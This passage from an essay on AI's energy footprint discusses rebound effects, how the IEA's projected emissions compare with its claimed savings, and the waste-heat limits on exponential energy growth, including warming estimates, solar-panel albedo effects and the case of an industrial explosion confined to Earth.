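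AI's recent growth looks like the stronger form. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI data centres used 50% more electricity, the data centres must have done about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the same kind. The number of active users only tripled, so much of the remaining increase may have come from people moving to more demanding uses, such as video and AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

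This doesn't show how much of the growth came from efficiency gains. AI also became more useful, so people would have wanted more of it even at the old price. To measure the rebound, researchers would have to estimate how much AI people would have used if it had improved in every way except efficiency.

There is good reason to expect a large rebound while chips and power are scarce. If a company can sell all the computing it has and its software becomes twice as efficient, it will serve more customers or train a better model rather than switch off half its chips. For companies racing towards superintelligence, better efficiency mainly means more AI from the same electricity.

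### Added emissions and claimed savings

The savings claimed for AI are larger than its own emissions. The International Energy Agency's earlier estimate of 1.4 billion tonnes saved in 2035 is four times the 350 million tonnes it expects data centres to emit that year. The agency also estimates that proven uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of final consumption. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects data centres to use in 2030.

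But the emissions are much more certain than the savings. Companies that build data centres have to run them to earn their money back, while the savings depend on thousands of factories, utilities and building owners adopting new tools. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was the biggest obstacle. If only a quarter of the potential savings were achieved, they would be just enough to cancel the emissions.

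The comparison also leaves out economic growth. If AI makes people richer, they will probably buy more goods and travel more. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, enough to cancel much or all of the 3% saving. Zhang and colleagues expect a stronger effect, with each advanced technology multiplying energy use in the industries beneath it. The IEA expects a smaller effect because it thinks most of the growth will be in services and rich countries, where extra income requires relatively little extra energy. It also thinks energy policy will matter far more.

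The claimed savings also come mostly from existing kinds of AI, so they do little to justify the energy spent on pursuing a superintelligence.

### Waste heat

If a superintelligence set off an industrial explosion, energy use could grow far beyond these forecasts and would then reach the waste-heat limit that Naudé describes. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) calculates how long a planet can stay habitable while its energy use grows exponentially.

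Today's energy use releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, while human-made greenhouse gases trap about 2.7. Waste heat therefore adds about one sixty-seventh as much heat as greenhouse gases do, roughly half the share that Naudé gives it.

The planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, so waste heat of *Q* watts per square metre raises the temperature by

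Δ*T* = *T₀* [(1 + 4*Q* / ((1 − *α*)*S*))^(1/4) − 1]

Here *T₀* is the starting temperature of 288 kelvin, *S* is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre) and *α* is the share the Earth reflects, about 0.3. If energy use grows by a fraction *g* each year, it reaches that level after

*t* = ln(*Q* / 0.04) / ln(1 + *g*)

For example, 6°C of warming takes about 20 watts per square metre, or 510 times today's energy use. At 2% growth a year, energy use would reach that level in 315 years. The table adds two other levels and two other growth rates, all starting from today.

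| Warming from waste heat | Energy use compared with today | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8°C (as much heat as greenhouse gases trap now) | 67 times | 420 | 210 | 6 |
| 6°C (possible collapse of biodiversity) | 510 times | 630 | 315 | 9 |
| 42°C (the planet begins to lose its water) | 4,300 times | 840 | 420 | 12 |

The formula is deliberately simple and probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. The greenhouse gases already in the air have warmed the planet by more than the 0.8°C that the formula gives for the same amount of heat.

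Better efficiency would add little time. If engineers cut waste heat tenfold for the same output, total waste heat would take about 230 years to return to its earlier level with output growing 1% a year, but just over three years if output doubled every year.

Wind and hydropower add little heat directly, unlike fission and fusion, because they use energy already moving through the air and water. But they may not be able to supply an industry that keeps growing.

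A solar panel warms the planet only if it absorbs sunlight that the ground would have reflected. If 100 units of sunlight fall on a desert that reflects 30 of them, a panel that reflects only 5 absorbs 25 more units than the sand would. If the panel turns 20 units into electricity, it adds more heat to the planet than it supplies in power. On dark ground that reflects 10 units, the same panel adds only 5. A perfect panel, which reflected nothing and turned all the sunlight into electricity, would add heat equal to 30% of its power if the ground beneath it were as reflective as the planet as a whole.

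Solar power is also limited by the Earth's surface area. Perfect panels covering the entire planet, with no clouds in the way, would supply about 8,500 times today's energy use, but would leave no space for forests or farms. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that limit in 13 years. Mirrors in orbit could send down more sunlight, but that would heat the planet further.

### An industrial explosion confined to Earth

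A rescue would need energy use to double only a few times. Three doublings would supply plenty of power for carbon removal, and by Balbi and Lingam's formula the waste heat would add less than 0.1°C of warming. After three more doublings, the waste heat would match today's greenhouse heating. If energy use doubled every year, industry would therefore go from being able to repair the climate to seriously damaging it in about three years.

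Output can grow faster than energy use, and a superintelligence would presumably find ways to produce more with less energy. But every product takes some energy to make, so efficiency could only postpone the limit unless growth shifted to products that need hardly any.

People could also reflect more sunlight to offset the heat, but the amount needed would double each time energy use did. At 510 times today's use, they would have to reflect about 9% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and after three more doublings about 70%. Crops and solar panels would be short of light long before the figure reached 70%.

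Balbi and Lingam see moving industry into space as one way to keep growing. This would work best for computing, since a data centre in orbit could radiate its heat into space and send back only information. Power beamed to Earth would still heat the planet. Energy-hungry industry would also have to move before its heat became dangerous, and if industry doubled every year, people would have less than a decade to move it.

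Otherwise growth in energy use on Earth has to stop. One company or country would find it hard to stop alone, because it would lose all the extra output while its rivals kept heating the same planet.
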